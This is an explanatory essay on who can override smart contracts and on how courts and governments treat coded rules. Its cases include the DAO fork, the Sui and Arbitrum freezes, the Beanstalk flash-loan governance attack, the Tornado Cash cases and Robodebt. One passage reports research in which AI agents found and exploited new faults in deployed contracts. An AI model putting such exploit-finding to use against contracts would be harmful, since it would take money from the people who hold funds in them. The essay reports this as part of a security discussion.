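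There was also time to argue, because the code required ether that left the fund to stay in the new one for about four weeks before the attacker could spend it. Some developers proposed a new version of Ethereum's software that made an exception for this ether. At a chosen block, the software would move it, without the attacker's signature, to a contract from which the fund's members could reclaim their money.

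Nobody could impose this version on the network, so the miners, who did the validators' job at the time, and everyone else who ran a node had to decide whether to install it. In July 2016 most of them did. A minority kept the old software, under which the attacker still had the ether. This split the blockchain into two with the same earlier history, and someone who had owned 10 ether outside the fund now had 10 on each. The larger one kept the name Ethereum, and the other became Ethereum Classic, which, as Travers Smith notes, has never had the same following.

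Opponents of the fork could point to the fund's own terms, which gave the code priority over any description of it in English. They could argue that the attacker had called a function every member had accepted, so under the slogan "code is law" the result should stand. People who wanted an administrator to correct their payments could already use a bank. Opponents also worried that if Ethereum's users could undo this payment, a government or a large company could press them to undo others.

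Supporters replied that the function existed so that members could withdraw their own shares, and that nobody had joined the fund to let a stranger withdraw everyone else's. They could also say that the fork forced no one, since users who preferred the old rules could stay on the old chain. The software did allow that, but users who stayed could not ensure that exchanges and other users would value the old chain's coins as highly as the new chain's, so they could lose money by staying.

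Both sides had a point. Supporters wanted to honor what members thought the fund had promised, while opponents wanted to keep Ethereum's promise to run code as written. Members got their money back because enough people were willing to break Ethereum's promise once.

### How rare are overrides?

Counting contracts can understate the importance of overrides, because an abandoned test program counts as much as an exchange that holds millions. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that upgradeable proxies made up 3% of 44 million contracts. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) traced 32,186 proxies on Ethereum and found that only 583, or 1.81%, had ever received new code. Large thefts are a better test of who can change or stop the code, because they give somebody a strong reason to use whatever powers exist.

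After thieves stole $223 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Cetus in May 2025, the validators of Sui, the blockchain that Cetus runs on, froze $162 million of the money. *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025), a report by the security lab of Bybit, another exchange, explains how. The validators added the thieves' addresses to a private settings file and restarted their machines, which then refused any transaction from those addresses. Sui had had this feature since April 2023, but the public learned of it only when the validators used it.

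Taking the money back required a change to Sui's rules. The Sui Foundation, an organisation that supports the network, arranged a vote among the validators, weighted by the stake behind each one. For the change to pass, more than half of the stake had to vote yes or no, and the yes votes had to outweigh the no votes. Voting opened on 27 May and ended two days later, with 90.9% of the stake in favour. The Foundation left its own stake out of the count, which was sensible because Cetus's recovery plan included a loan from the Foundation.

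The new software let a chosen address act on the thieves' behalf for exactly two transactions, which moved the money to a wallet with six keys, any four of which could release it. Cetus, the Foundation and the auditing firm OtterSec were to hold two keys each. In *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, Jakobson compared the vote to the fork over The DAO. The whole process took about a week this time.

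Arbitrum's Security Council, an emergency body, intervened in April 2026 after a theft from a project called KelpDAO. Thieves had taken tokens worth about $292 million by getting a single verifier to confirm a false message. About $71 million of the proceeds reached Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions away from Ethereum and records the results there. The council has 12 keys, any nine of which can together change the network's core contracts immediately.

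The council used this power three days after the theft. According to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with one that could impersonate the thief. It then sent the ether from the thief's address to one that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could open, and restored the old contract. These steps took a single transaction and did not require the thief's private key.

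Most replies on Arbitrum's forum thanked the council, but several asked when it may do this again and who may request it. In one of them, Robby Greenfield pointed out that the code doesn't limit this power to cases of theft. He is right, because a council that can replace the contract can give the new version any function it likes. This time the council impersonated a thief, but it could use the same nine keys to impersonate an honest user.

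Releasing the money was much slower. A preliminary vote passed on 8 May with 90.96% support, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* lists further steps, including a three-day delay and a stage of 14 to 16 days. Cryptonewz's *Arbitrum delegates back $71 Million ETH recovery plan despite U.S. seizure fight* (2026) reports that the rules delay any transfer by at least eight days.

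By then, some victims of North Korean terrorism who held unpaid American court judgments against the country also wanted the ether, because investigators had linked the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Their lawyer, Gerstein, served a restraining notice on the DAO in its own forum (*Constitutional AIP*). The court later allowed the vote and, according to Index.vn, the transfer process. A court order could do little while the thief alone controlled the ether, but the court had someone it could order once the council had moved it.

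Bybit's lab surveyed 166 blockchains and found 16 that could already freeze a user's money and 19 more that might need only modest changes to do so. Five of the 16 keep a public blacklist in their code, ten use private settings files like Sui's, and one uses a smart contract that its administrator can update immediately. Several added the feature after a theft. BNB Chain did so in 2022, when an attacker created tokens worth about $570 million. Its team paused the blockchain and blacklisted the attacker, who moved only $100–110 million off the chain.

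The lab searched the code with Claude Opus 4.1, and analysts checked the results by hand. The model made some errors, such as mistaking a feature that lets users block unwanted senders for a power to freeze accounts. The survey probably understates how many chains can override their users, because it looked for blacklists. Ethereum is on neither list, although its users moved an attacker's ether in 2016. Arbitrum was one of the 19, and its council acted the following spring by a different method.

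A court can also order the holders of an upgrade key to use it. In February 2022, thieves took 120,000 ether, worth over $320 million, from Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains. Jump Crypto, a trading firm that had helped develop Wormhole, replaced the money. The thieves later put some of the proceeds in Oasis, an application that lets users borrow against cryptocurrency held in smart contracts. FXStreet (2023) reported that on 16 February 2023, friendly hackers showed the company behind Oasis a way to take the assets out.

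Five days later the English High Court ordered the company to "take all necessary steps" to seize the assets in the thieves' wallet, as quoted in *High Court orders ethical crypto hack* (2024). Four of the 12 upgrade keys were enough to upgrade the contracts. According to Blockworks' *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million* (2023), the key-holders added a new signer that day and removed him after he had moved the thieves' deposits into his own account. The recovery came to about $140 million after the thieves' loans were repaid.

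According to OODA Loop, Oasis said its keys existed only to protect users' assets in an attack and that it had not known they could be used this way. The court order applied regardless of what Oasis had intended. A user who wanted to know whether anyone could take his deposit had to consider everything the keys made possible, including uses their holders had not discovered.

The court gave both the victims and the thieves at least one safeguard that the code could not provide. In the High Court of Justice's *Tai Mo Shan Limited v Oazo Apps Limited* (2024), a judge released the assets to Jump's affiliate in July 2024, but only after giving the thieves a few extra days to object. They had ignored the case for 17 months, and the judge admitted to some hesitation. By contrast, a blockchain's validators have no duty to hear from the account holder before they freeze an account.

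Overrides are therefore common enough that anyone relying on a smart contract should ask who could carry one out. But they are an unreliable remedy. Sui's validators froze almost three-quarters of the money taken from Cetus, while Arbitrum's council caught only about a quarter of KelpDAO's loss because the rest had gone elsewhere. These cases also made the news because the overrides worked, so they may overstate how often overrides succeed.

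### When attackers capture the override

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, let its members change the code by vote. Members who deposited tokens received voting power immediately. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes a faster procedure for emergencies, under which a proposal could take effect after 24 hours if about two-thirds of the votes supported it.

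In April 2022 an attacker proposed sending himself the project's money and waited out the 24 hours. He then took a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays the loan within it. In that single transaction, the attacker turned the borrowed money into tokens, gained about 80% of the votes, passed his proposal, collected the funds and repaid the loan.

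Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' own account, says that the attacker took about $77 million of users' assets. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) gives a higher figure, which probably includes Beanstalk's own tokens. The team paused the contract, but only after the money had gone. The Paypers reported that an audit missed the problem because the developers introduced it after the auditors had finished.

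The 24-hour wait gave members time to read the proposal, but it failed because the attacker did not need any votes until the wait was over. If the wait had come between the vote and the payment, he could not have used a flash loan, because he would have had to repay it before the proposal took effect. Members would also have seen that a stranger had just won the vote.

An attacker can also capture a token vote without a flash loan. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, explains that a majority can generally vote itself the treasury, and that this is most attractive when the treasury is worth a lot compared with the tokens. Suppose a DAO holds $100 million and its voting tokens are worth $120 million in total. An attacker who could buy 51% of them at that price would spend about $61 million, and could then take the treasury and make about $39 million even if the tokens became worthless.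 In practice, the purchases would push up the price, which gives the DAO some protection.

Someone who steals a contract's upgrade key can also change its code. An attacker who obtained the PAID Network administrator's key installed new code that allowed the attacker to create and destroy the network's tokens, according to *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025).

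Drift, an exchange, split control among the members of a security council but still lost about $285 million in April 2026. According to Travers Smith's briefing, the attackers posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited over $1 million of their own to win trust. They eventually got the council's signatures on transactions that they could use later. With the council's powers, they made a worthless token acceptable as collateral, removed the limits on withdrawals and took about half of the assets in the exchange's vaults in 12 minutes. Drift's code imposed no delay on the council's decisions, so nobody had time to stop the attackers.

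### Repair against commitment

If someone can change a rule after it starts running, mistakes can be fixed, but the rule then binds only as far as that person is bound. Suppose the programmer of the roofing contract mistyped the café owner's address. If nobody can change the contract, a report of bad work will send the $10,000 to a stranger, and nobody involved can prevent it even though they can all see it coming. Some developers accept that risk and give up the keys that would let them make changes. The developers of Tornado Cash, a tool for hiding the source of payments, did this for its main contracts.

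Anyone with an upgrade key can correct the address or replace it with their own. The bond is worthless if the contractor has the key, and if the programmer has it, both parties must trust the programmer. They could require the owner and the contractor to both sign any change. But a contractor who knows he has lost the bond gains nothing by correcting the address, so he could demand a share of the money for his signature.

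The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks automatic enforcement is the wrong goal. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025), he says he has long considered smart contracts "a dumb idea" because "a human process is actually a security feature". A bank clerk who sees an order to transfer a client's entire savings can call the client first. Beanstalk's code had no such step and paid the attacker as soon as the votes were in. After the attack, Beanstalk required changes to go through a wallet with several human key-holders.

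He made the remark about research in which AI agents attacked smart contracts. In simulations, two models from 2025 examined 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known faults, and both found two new exploitable ones. The simulated thefts were worth $3,694, barely more than the $3,476 it cost to run one of the models. But finding faults gets cheaper as models improve, which makes a contract that nobody can repair a riskier place to keep money.

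Schneier's argument is strong against code that acts at once and cannot be reversed, but weaker as a case for human key-holders, because attackers also target them. The people at Drift had met the attackers in person and trusted them. Hacken's figures on compromised keys also support this concern. A human check adds security only if the reviewers have time to look, understand what they are approving and would lose something by getting it wrong.

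A time delay is one of several ways to limit what the holder of the power to change code can do, while keeping the ability to repair it. If new code takes effect only 30 days after its approval, users can read it and withdraw their money first. This suits an exchange, whose customers are free to leave, better than a bond, which the contractor has locked up so that he cannot withdraw it. A delay also makes urgent repairs dangerous, because thieves can use a published correction to find the fault a month before the correction takes effect.

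Splitting the keys reduces the damage that one dishonest or careless person can do. If a change needs k of n keys, any k holders can make it and any n − k + 1 can block it. Arbitrum's council needs nine of 12, so four members can block a change. Oasis needed only four of 12, so it was easy to act, and blocking a change would have taken nine members. Under Sui's plan for the Cetus money, the holders of any four of six keys could act and the holders of any three could block them, so an organisation with two keys could do neither alone. These counts apply only if the holders decide independently, but twelve employees of one company may sign whatever their employer tells them to.

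A third design lets the people who must act quickly pause the code but not change it. Someone who steals a pause key can disrupt the system but cannot send himself the money. A larger group can then hold the power to change the code, with a delay before any change takes effect. Arbitrum's procedure in April 2026 resembled this design, since the council froze the ether and left its release to a vote. But the council chose to limit itself, because its keys would have let it send the ether anywhere.

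For the roofing contract, an arbitrator could have a key that stops payment for seven days, while any change to the code would need both the owner and the contractor to sign. If someone had stolen the surveyor's key, the arbitrator would have a week to warn the owner and the contractor. The code would also have to limit how often the arbitrator can use his key, because otherwise he could keep the bond frozen until one of them paid him to release it.

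## What do courts and legislatures make of smart contracts?

Suppose the roofing contract has paid the $10,000 bond to the café owner, and the contractor believes the surveyor's report was wrong. He cannot reverse the payment, but he can sue the café owner. A judge then has to decide whether the two had a contract, what its code meant and whether the contractor should get the money back. Judges and law reformers have answered such questions mostly with rules older than blockchains. They have had more trouble with programs that nobody owns or runs.

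### Is there a contract?

Most contracts in English law need no special form. The parties need an agreement, something of value from each side, terms certain enough to apply, and an intention to be legally bound. In November 2021, after a call for evidence, the Law Commission advised the government that smart contracts could meet these requirements. Its announcement of that advice, *The law of England and Wales can accommodate smart legal contracts*, described the existing law as "clearly able to facilitate and support" their use. In 2017, Arizona's legislature had instead passed a statute that stops courts from refusing to enforce a contract merely because it contains a smart contract term.

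The roofing contract would pass easily, because the owner and the contractor negotiated its terms. The case is harder when someone sends ether to a program whose author she has never met. They have a contract only if a reasonable observer would think that both meant to take on legal duties, and people who play a blockchain game usually don't mean to do that.

Slaughter and May's *UK Law Commission confirms flexibility of the common law* (2021) identifies deeds and private international law as two areas that remained uncertain. Deeds are formal documents that English law requires for transactions such as most transfers of land. A witness must watch the signing of a deed, which is awkward if the signature is a blockchain transaction. Private international law determines whose courts and laws apply to a cross-border dispute. The parties to a smart contract may not know each other's country,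 and the validators who run it may be in dozens of countries. The parties can avoid much of the problem by choosing a law in advance.

### What the code means

Suppose the owner and the contractor put their whole agreement into code, and the programmer named the deadline "last_day_for_report" and set it to 31 July. The program treats that as the first moment of 31 July. When the surveyor reports bad work at noon that day, the program has already returned the bond to the contractor. The parties agree on what the program did but dispute whether they had given the surveyor until the end of the day.

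English courts interpret a written contract by asking what it would mean to a reasonable person who knew the background. The Law Commission proposed extending this test slightly for code, by asking what the term would mean to a "reasonable coder". That coder would know how the computer reads the date, but might also conclude from the name that the surveyor could report at any time on the last day.

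A clear contract in English can still contain a typing error, and English judges can correct a document that fails to record what both parties agreed. They can treat code the same way, even if, as some object, code cannot be ambiguous because it means whatever the computer does. A judge cannot edit the blockchain, but she can order the contractor to send back 10,000 tokens in a new transaction.

The parties can prevent some of these disputes by deciding in advance what happens if the text and the code differ. Walker Morris' *Newsflash*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's advice, recommends terms on how the two relate and who bears the risk if the code performs badly. The parties may give the code priority, as the terms of The DAO did. Such a clause would make it harder to argue that the code doesn't reflect what they agreed, but it would not excuse fraud.

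### Mistakes between programs

In April 2017, customers of a Singapore exchange bought ether at about 250 times its market price, in trades that no person had reviewed. The Singapore Court of Appeal decided the resulting dispute in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the leading case on mistakes in trades between programs.

Quoine, which ran the exchange, changed some passwords, but its staff failed to update the program that placed most of the exchange's orders, and those orders disappeared. The exchange's software then wrongly calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money were short of collateral. It used their bitcoin to buy ether at the best price on offer. The only offers left came from B2C2, a trading company whose program had run short of market data and defaulted to a price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market price was about 0.04. B2C2 received roughly 3,092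 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were not binding because the customers had bought by mistake.

The law on such mistakes depends on what the other side knew. In a Singapore case from 2003, a website listed printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them. The courts did not hold the seller to the orders because the buyers knew the price was an error. In Quoine's case, nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted, and at what time.

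The law firm Kingsley Napley reports that the trial judge accepted that the customers honestly believed the exchange had safeguards against such trades. Because the programs did only what people had written them to do, he treated them as tools and looked at what B2C2's programmer knew. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the Court of Appeal kept this approach but extended the period it covers, so the programmer's knowledge counts from the time of writing the program until the contract is formed. Quoine therefore had to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and that he had acted to exploit this. According to *Algorithmic contracts*, on the Singapore Law Review's website, the majority found that B2C2 had not contemplated such a mistake.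 Quoine lost on breach of contract, but the court rejected B2C2's claim that the exchange had held the bitcoin on trust.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His test would have undone the trades, and its advantage is that it doesn't reward a programmer for failing to think about who might accept an absurd price. The majority's rule is more predictable. Mance's test would give losing traders more reason to sue, because a price that is 1.5 times too high might not be an obvious mistake in the way that one 250 times too high is.

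Both approaches assume that people can predict what a program will do. The programs in this case always gave the same output for the same input. But a programmer may have no idea what price a system that learns from data will offer, so the programmer's knowledge would be a poor guide to whether anyone took unfair advantage.

Quoine used its technical power to override the programs' result. The court held this unlawful because Quoine had promised in ordinary English that trades were final and had no legal excuse for breaking that promise.

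### Tornado Cash and the meaning of property

A court can order an exchange such as Quoine to pay, and the English High Court could order the company behind Oasis to use its keys. No company controls the main contracts of Tornado Cash, whose developers gave up their keys in 2020. Each contract holds a pool of equal deposits, for example of 10 ether. A user deposits 10 ether and keeps a secret number. Later she uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that one of the deposits is hers, without revealing which, and withdraws 10 ether to a new address.

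In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including money stolen by North Korea's Lazarus group. Six users sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* (2024).

The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that owners can keep other people out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the unchangeable pools, which kept working throughout the sanctions. The Treasury's regulations also defined property to include contracts and services. The judges held that the pools were not contracts, because an agreement needs at least two parties and a user of the pools had no other party to agree with. They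 also held that the pools were not services, which involve someone's effort for others, and compared them to tools instead.

The judges acknowledged that their decision left a gap in a 1977 law and said that Congress, not the courts, should fill it. The decision is also narrow, since it concerns the word "property" in one statute. A pool with an upgrade key would be a different case, because the key's holder could shut people out. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025, as Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* reports.

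### The prosecution of Roman Storm

The people who built the pools still faced prosecution after the decision about them. Federal prosecutors in New York charged Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, with conspiracies to launder money, to run an unlicensed money transmitting business and to violate sanctions. They alleged that he knowingly helped criminals hide over $1 billion, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. In August 2025, after a four-week trial, a jury convicted him on the licensing charge and could not agree on the other two.

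Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him. She heard arguments in April 2026 but did not rule at the hearing, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. Storm's lawyers said that ordinary people also used Tornado Cash, and that maintaining a lawful business did not make him an accomplice of the criminals who used it. Prosecutors replied that his work had helped the launderers and that he had profited from it. They had asked to retry the two undecided charges in October, but an industry lobbyist who attended said the judge was focused on dates at the end of the year. Storm, who stands convicted on one other charge, remained on bail after the hearing.

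His strongest argument is that he never held users' money and could not stop the pools. But he and his partners also ran a website that made the pools easy to use, and they could have changed or closed it. The more the case rests on that website, and on what he knew while he ran it, the less it threatens programmers who only publish code.

The D.C. Circuit, another appeals court, has upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran an older mixing service, Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found enough of a connection to Washington to try him there. Storm disputes New York's connection to his case, so the decision may help prosecutors. It helps them less on the licensing charge, because Bitcoin Fog took custody of its customers' coins.

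Earlier, in May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, another of Tornado Cash's developers, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. The court rejected his argument that he could not stop the program, saying that he and his colleagues had chosen to build it without a way to prevent abuse, and he appealed.

### Who pays when a DAO loses in court?

Giving control to token holders does not exempt a project from the law either. In 2021, the company that created the Ooki DAO's trading program transferred control of it to the DAO's token holders. In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO for offering trades that only registered firms may offer. The CFTC had no address for the DAO, so it delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post on its forum.

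A federal judge in California accepted this delivery and held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group that people can sue under its common name. In June 2023 he imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website to shut down. Nobody defended the DAO, so it lost by default and the CFTC never had to prove its theory at trial. The theory treated token holders as members only if they had voted, and one of the agency's commissioners objected that this would punish people for taking part.

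Lido, a DAO that stakes ether for its users, appeared in court through some of its investors. In *Samuels v Lido DAO* (2024), a man who had lost money on Lido's tokens argued that the DAO was a general partnership. In California, people who carry on a business together for profit can form one without meaning to. The judge let the claim proceed against the DAO and three investment firms that had allegedly helped run it, but dismissed a fourth firm because the complaint included too little about its role. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the firms owed him anything.

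The label matters because each partner is personally liable for all of a partnership's debts. If a DAO owes $1 million and has $200,000, the creditor could pursue any one partner for the other $800,000. Even someone who joined to vote on software and holds 1% of the tokens could lose personal assets, such as a house, to pay the debt.

Several American states let DAOs limit their members' liability. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021, which caps members' losses at what they put in. As first enacted, the statute allowed a DAO managed by algorithm to register only if its smart contracts could be changed. In 2024 Wyoming added a legal form for non-profit associations of at least 100 members, which cannot pay out profits but can own property and appear in court. Under Utah's 2023 statute, if a DAO refuses to obey a judgment, members who voted against paying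 lose some of their protection and become liable in proportion to their voting rights.

These laws protect a DAO's members in return for making the DAO an organisation that creditors can find and courts can order to act. They don't put its code above the law. Members who want a DAO that nobody can give orders to have little reason to register it, but if they don't, they risk a judge treating them as partners.

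### Europe's rule on stopping a smart contract

The European Union went further and required some smart contracts to have an off switch. Article 36 of its Data Act covers programs that carry out agreements to share data. A tractor maker might use one to release a farmer's machine data to a repair firm for a fee. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains that the duties fall on the programs' vendors and on people who deploy them for others. They must control access, keep records of the code and transactions, make the program consistent with the agreement, and provide a safe way to stop or interrupt it. The article does not apply to a roofing bond or to most of the exchanges that thieves have robbed.

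In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delete Article 36, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Digital Omnibus Update*. A revised draft from May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the deletion. Its stated reasons are that words such as "robustness" have no clear definition, there are no agreed technical standards, the procedure for showing compliance is unclear, and an off switch may be incompatible with public blockchains.

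The first three are reasonable complaints about drafting. The fourth overstates the technical problem, since developers on Ethereum already add pause functions to contracts. The rule does exclude contracts whose makers have deliberately left nobody able to stop them. It also doesn't specify who should be able to stop a contract. If the tractor maker can, the repair firm has less assurance that the data will keep coming.

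The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, announced that the member states had agreed their position on the package. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* notes that negotiations could begin only after the European Parliament had adopted its own position. Article 36 therefore remained law, though it might soon be repealed.

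### How close have courts come to "code is law"?

An American criminal case that ended in November 2026 seems to offer the best support for the slogan. On Ethereum, whoever assembles a block can profit from the order of the transactions in it. Trading bots look for a large pending purchase, buy the same token just before it and sell just after it has pushed up the price. In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, turned this practice against the bots.

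The brothers submitted eight purchases as bait, and the bots placed their own orders around them. An intermediary called a relay was supposed to hide the contents of the planned block until a validator had committed to it by signing. The brothers' validator signed a version with two essential fields set to zero, so the block could never be valid. The relay did not check the fields and revealed the contents. The brothers then built a different block, in which the bots still bought the tokens but the brothers sold to them instead of buying. They gained about $25 million in 12 seconds and paid a penalty of about one ether.

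Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud. A jury could not agree on a verdict in 2025, and on 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them. *MIT Brothers Beat 'First Of Its Kind' $25M Crypto Heist Case* (Villani, 2026) reports that she concluded the government had not shown that they used lies or deception. According to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case*, she reasoned that the bait was not a lie, because submitting a transaction to Ethereum's public queue does not promise that it will end up in a block. She also found that the zeros were false but did not influence the relay, because it never checked them. She described Ethereum as a highly adversarial place with no terms of use, and added that she was not judging the brothers' morals.

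Even here, the judge applied the ordinary definition of fraud and found no false statement that mattered. She did not reason that the brothers could keep the money because the software let them take it. The lack of terms was part of the evidence. Quoine's users had agreed to terms, which is one reason the Singapore judges reached their result by enforcing a promise. Even with the same code, the brothers might have been guilty if they had lied to a person or if the network's users had all agreed not to do what they did.

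Courts have treated the use of code as conduct subject to the law. The code's behavior still affects the outcome, because it is evidence of what people promised and who was in control. The developers of Tornado Cash put its pools beyond the reach of any court order by giving up their keys, but the developers themselves remained subject to the courts.

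## Can computable law constrain a government?

A government writes the law, runs many of the programs that apply it and employs the police who enforce court orders. If it publishes its code, anyone can rerun a decision and show if an official broke the rules. But a program can apply a wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people much faster than officials could by hand.

The invented child benefit shows both effects. A family with two children and an income of 2,600 should get 340 a month. If an official pays them 310, they can run the published program, get 340 and use the result in an appeal. But if a programmer has entered the reduction as 15% instead of 10%, almost every family above the income threshold loses money in the same month, and anyone who reruns the program gets the same wrong answer as the ministry.

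### What governments have published

In 2018, a New Zealand team of legislative drafters, policy specialists and software developers spent three weeks trying to code two Acts, one on holidays and one on rebates of local property tax. According to a 2020 OECD summary, the team showed that coding the rules was feasible, but found it difficult where nobody had designed the policy with code in mind. The government then applied the method to a planning tool for parents and a calculator that shows people on low incomes how large a rebate they can claim. Both tools give advice and have no legal force.

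France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 treats a public body's source code as an administrative document, which people can request unless an exception such as security applies. An agency that uses an algorithm to decide someone's case must tell that person and, if asked, explain how the algorithm worked. In 2018 the Constitutional Council ruled that no agency may base a decision entirely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control.

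The French tax authority published its income tax program in 2016, but outsiders could not run it. Denis Merigoux, one of the developers of the programming language Catala, and two colleagues found that it depended on other software, which the authority had withheld for security reasons. They rebuilt the missing part and, with the authority's help, tested their version on its private test cases. The authority has since worked with Catala's developers on rewriting the calculation in Catala.

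Merigoux and colleagues found a mistake in the official implementation of French family benefits when they encoded the law in Catala. This kind of check could hold an agency to the law, though it took specialists to carry it out. The programs have no legal force in France, and a court that finds a difference between a program and the statute applies the statute.

In July 2026 the OECD opened a consultation on "law as code", which it defines more narrowly than "rules as code", as a state-authorised, executable version of the law in force that agencies, courts and businesses can share. Under this definition, the legal text remains binding and the code does not decide individual cases. Where an official has discretion, the code should show that discretion explicitly instead of replacing it with a fixed rule.

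On 15 October 2026, Austria's parliament rejected a Green motion to make law as code part of the government's digital strategy, according to *Nationalrat beauftragt GeoSphere Austria mit Betrieb der nationalen Schadensdatenbank zu Naturereignissen* (2026), a bulletin from the parliament's press service, Parlamentskorrespondenz. Members instead adopted a resolution from the governing parties that asks the government for a report on which areas of law are suitable, with proposals for pilot projects, a timetable and a funding plan.

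According to news.at, the statute would take precedence over any coded version, and people would still make discretionary decisions. The resolution sets no deadline for the report. The FPÖ, an opposition party that voted for the resolution, complains that it creates no legal duty and that such resolutions are discarded when the parliamentary term ends (FPÖ, 2026). Austria had already run a pilot from 2022 to 2024 that tried to automate parts of an EU regulation. The pilot is now listed as inactive.

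Germany's federal and state digital ministers have agreed on a larger, three-year trial, due to start in early 2027, according to mobiFlip's *Gesetze als Programmcode*. It will draw on a project in Thuringia that has used coded rules and AI to check several dozen building permit applications. The federal digital ministry is already buying software for people who draft laws. Its tender, BMDS's *Rahmenvereinbarung über die Bereitstellung einer Software sowie begleitender Unterstützungsleistungen* (2026), allows up to €4 million over 48 months.

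In his presentation *Law as Code*, Schmid (2026), the ministry official in charge of the subject, describes the coded version as existing in parallel with the text, but he does not discuss its legal force. On that question, SPRIND, the German federal innovation agency that initiated the OECD consultation, maintains in its own *Law as Code* that the code neither changes the law nor decides individual cases.

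But SPRIND also wants the state to determine "with binding effect" how software interprets and applies the law. These two aims are hard to reconcile. If every benefits office had to use the official model, its interpretation of "disabled" would settle nearly every claim, because few people appeal. A court could still overrule that interpretation, but until one did, the model would have much of the practical effect of law without the formal status.

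### Programs that already make decisions

Even in a country where published code has no legal effect, an agency's software can have it if the legislature lets the agency issue decisions by computer. Lindqvist (2026), in *Insights from Europe’s shift to digital legislation*, reports that the Dutch tax administration processes more than 50 million decisions a year with rule-based systems. Denmark tests every new law to make sure agencies can carry it out digitally.

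Three weeks before it asked for the report, Austria's lower house voted to let agencies fully automate decisions such as fee notices and general subsidies. According to OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), agencies must label these decisions as automated. Recipients can object within two weeks, and a person must then decide the case afresh. The upper house approved the law on 8 October.

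The opposition objected that agencies, not parliament, would choose what to automate. An agency can also cancel an automated decision within two months if it suspects a mistake, which leaves the recipient unsure whether she can rely on it. In OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), a Green member of the upper house warns of "digital arbitrariness" because nobody may know how an AI system reached its result. epicenter.works' *Offener Brief AVG* cites the Netherlands, where algorithmic risk profiling led officials to wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of fraud. Some lost their homes or custody of their children, and the government eventually resigned.

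The right to a human decision strongly protects people who know that something is wrong. A family that receives 340 instead of 400 may not notice the error, and two weeks is a short time to find it. Published code would help the family, or an advice charity acting for them, check the sum in time. But the new Austrian resolution only calls for a report, so it does not oblige any agency to publish the software behind its decisions.

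### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits, using a calculation that had no basis in law. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law required officials to calculate each payment from that fortnight's income. The tax office had only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. The scheme began with a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. It used a program that compared the two records and sent people requests to explain any difference.

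Many people could not show what they had earned because they no longer had payslips from years earlier, and others never saw the letter. In those cases the program spread the tax office's income total evenly over the period and treated the average as the person's income in every fortnight.

A simplified example shows the error. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A woman is out of work from July to December and correctly receives $500 for each of 13 fortnights. In January she finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the financial year.

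| | July to December, actual | July to December, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $450 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| "Debt" over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

Her yearly income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The program therefore calculates that she received $450 too much each time she claimed. This would be correct for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits often have irregular work.

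Officials had used averaging before, but checked only about 20,000 mismatches a year. The new system let the department start up to 20,000 checks a week. It also left the recipient to disprove the debt, although the law required the department to establish that she owed it.

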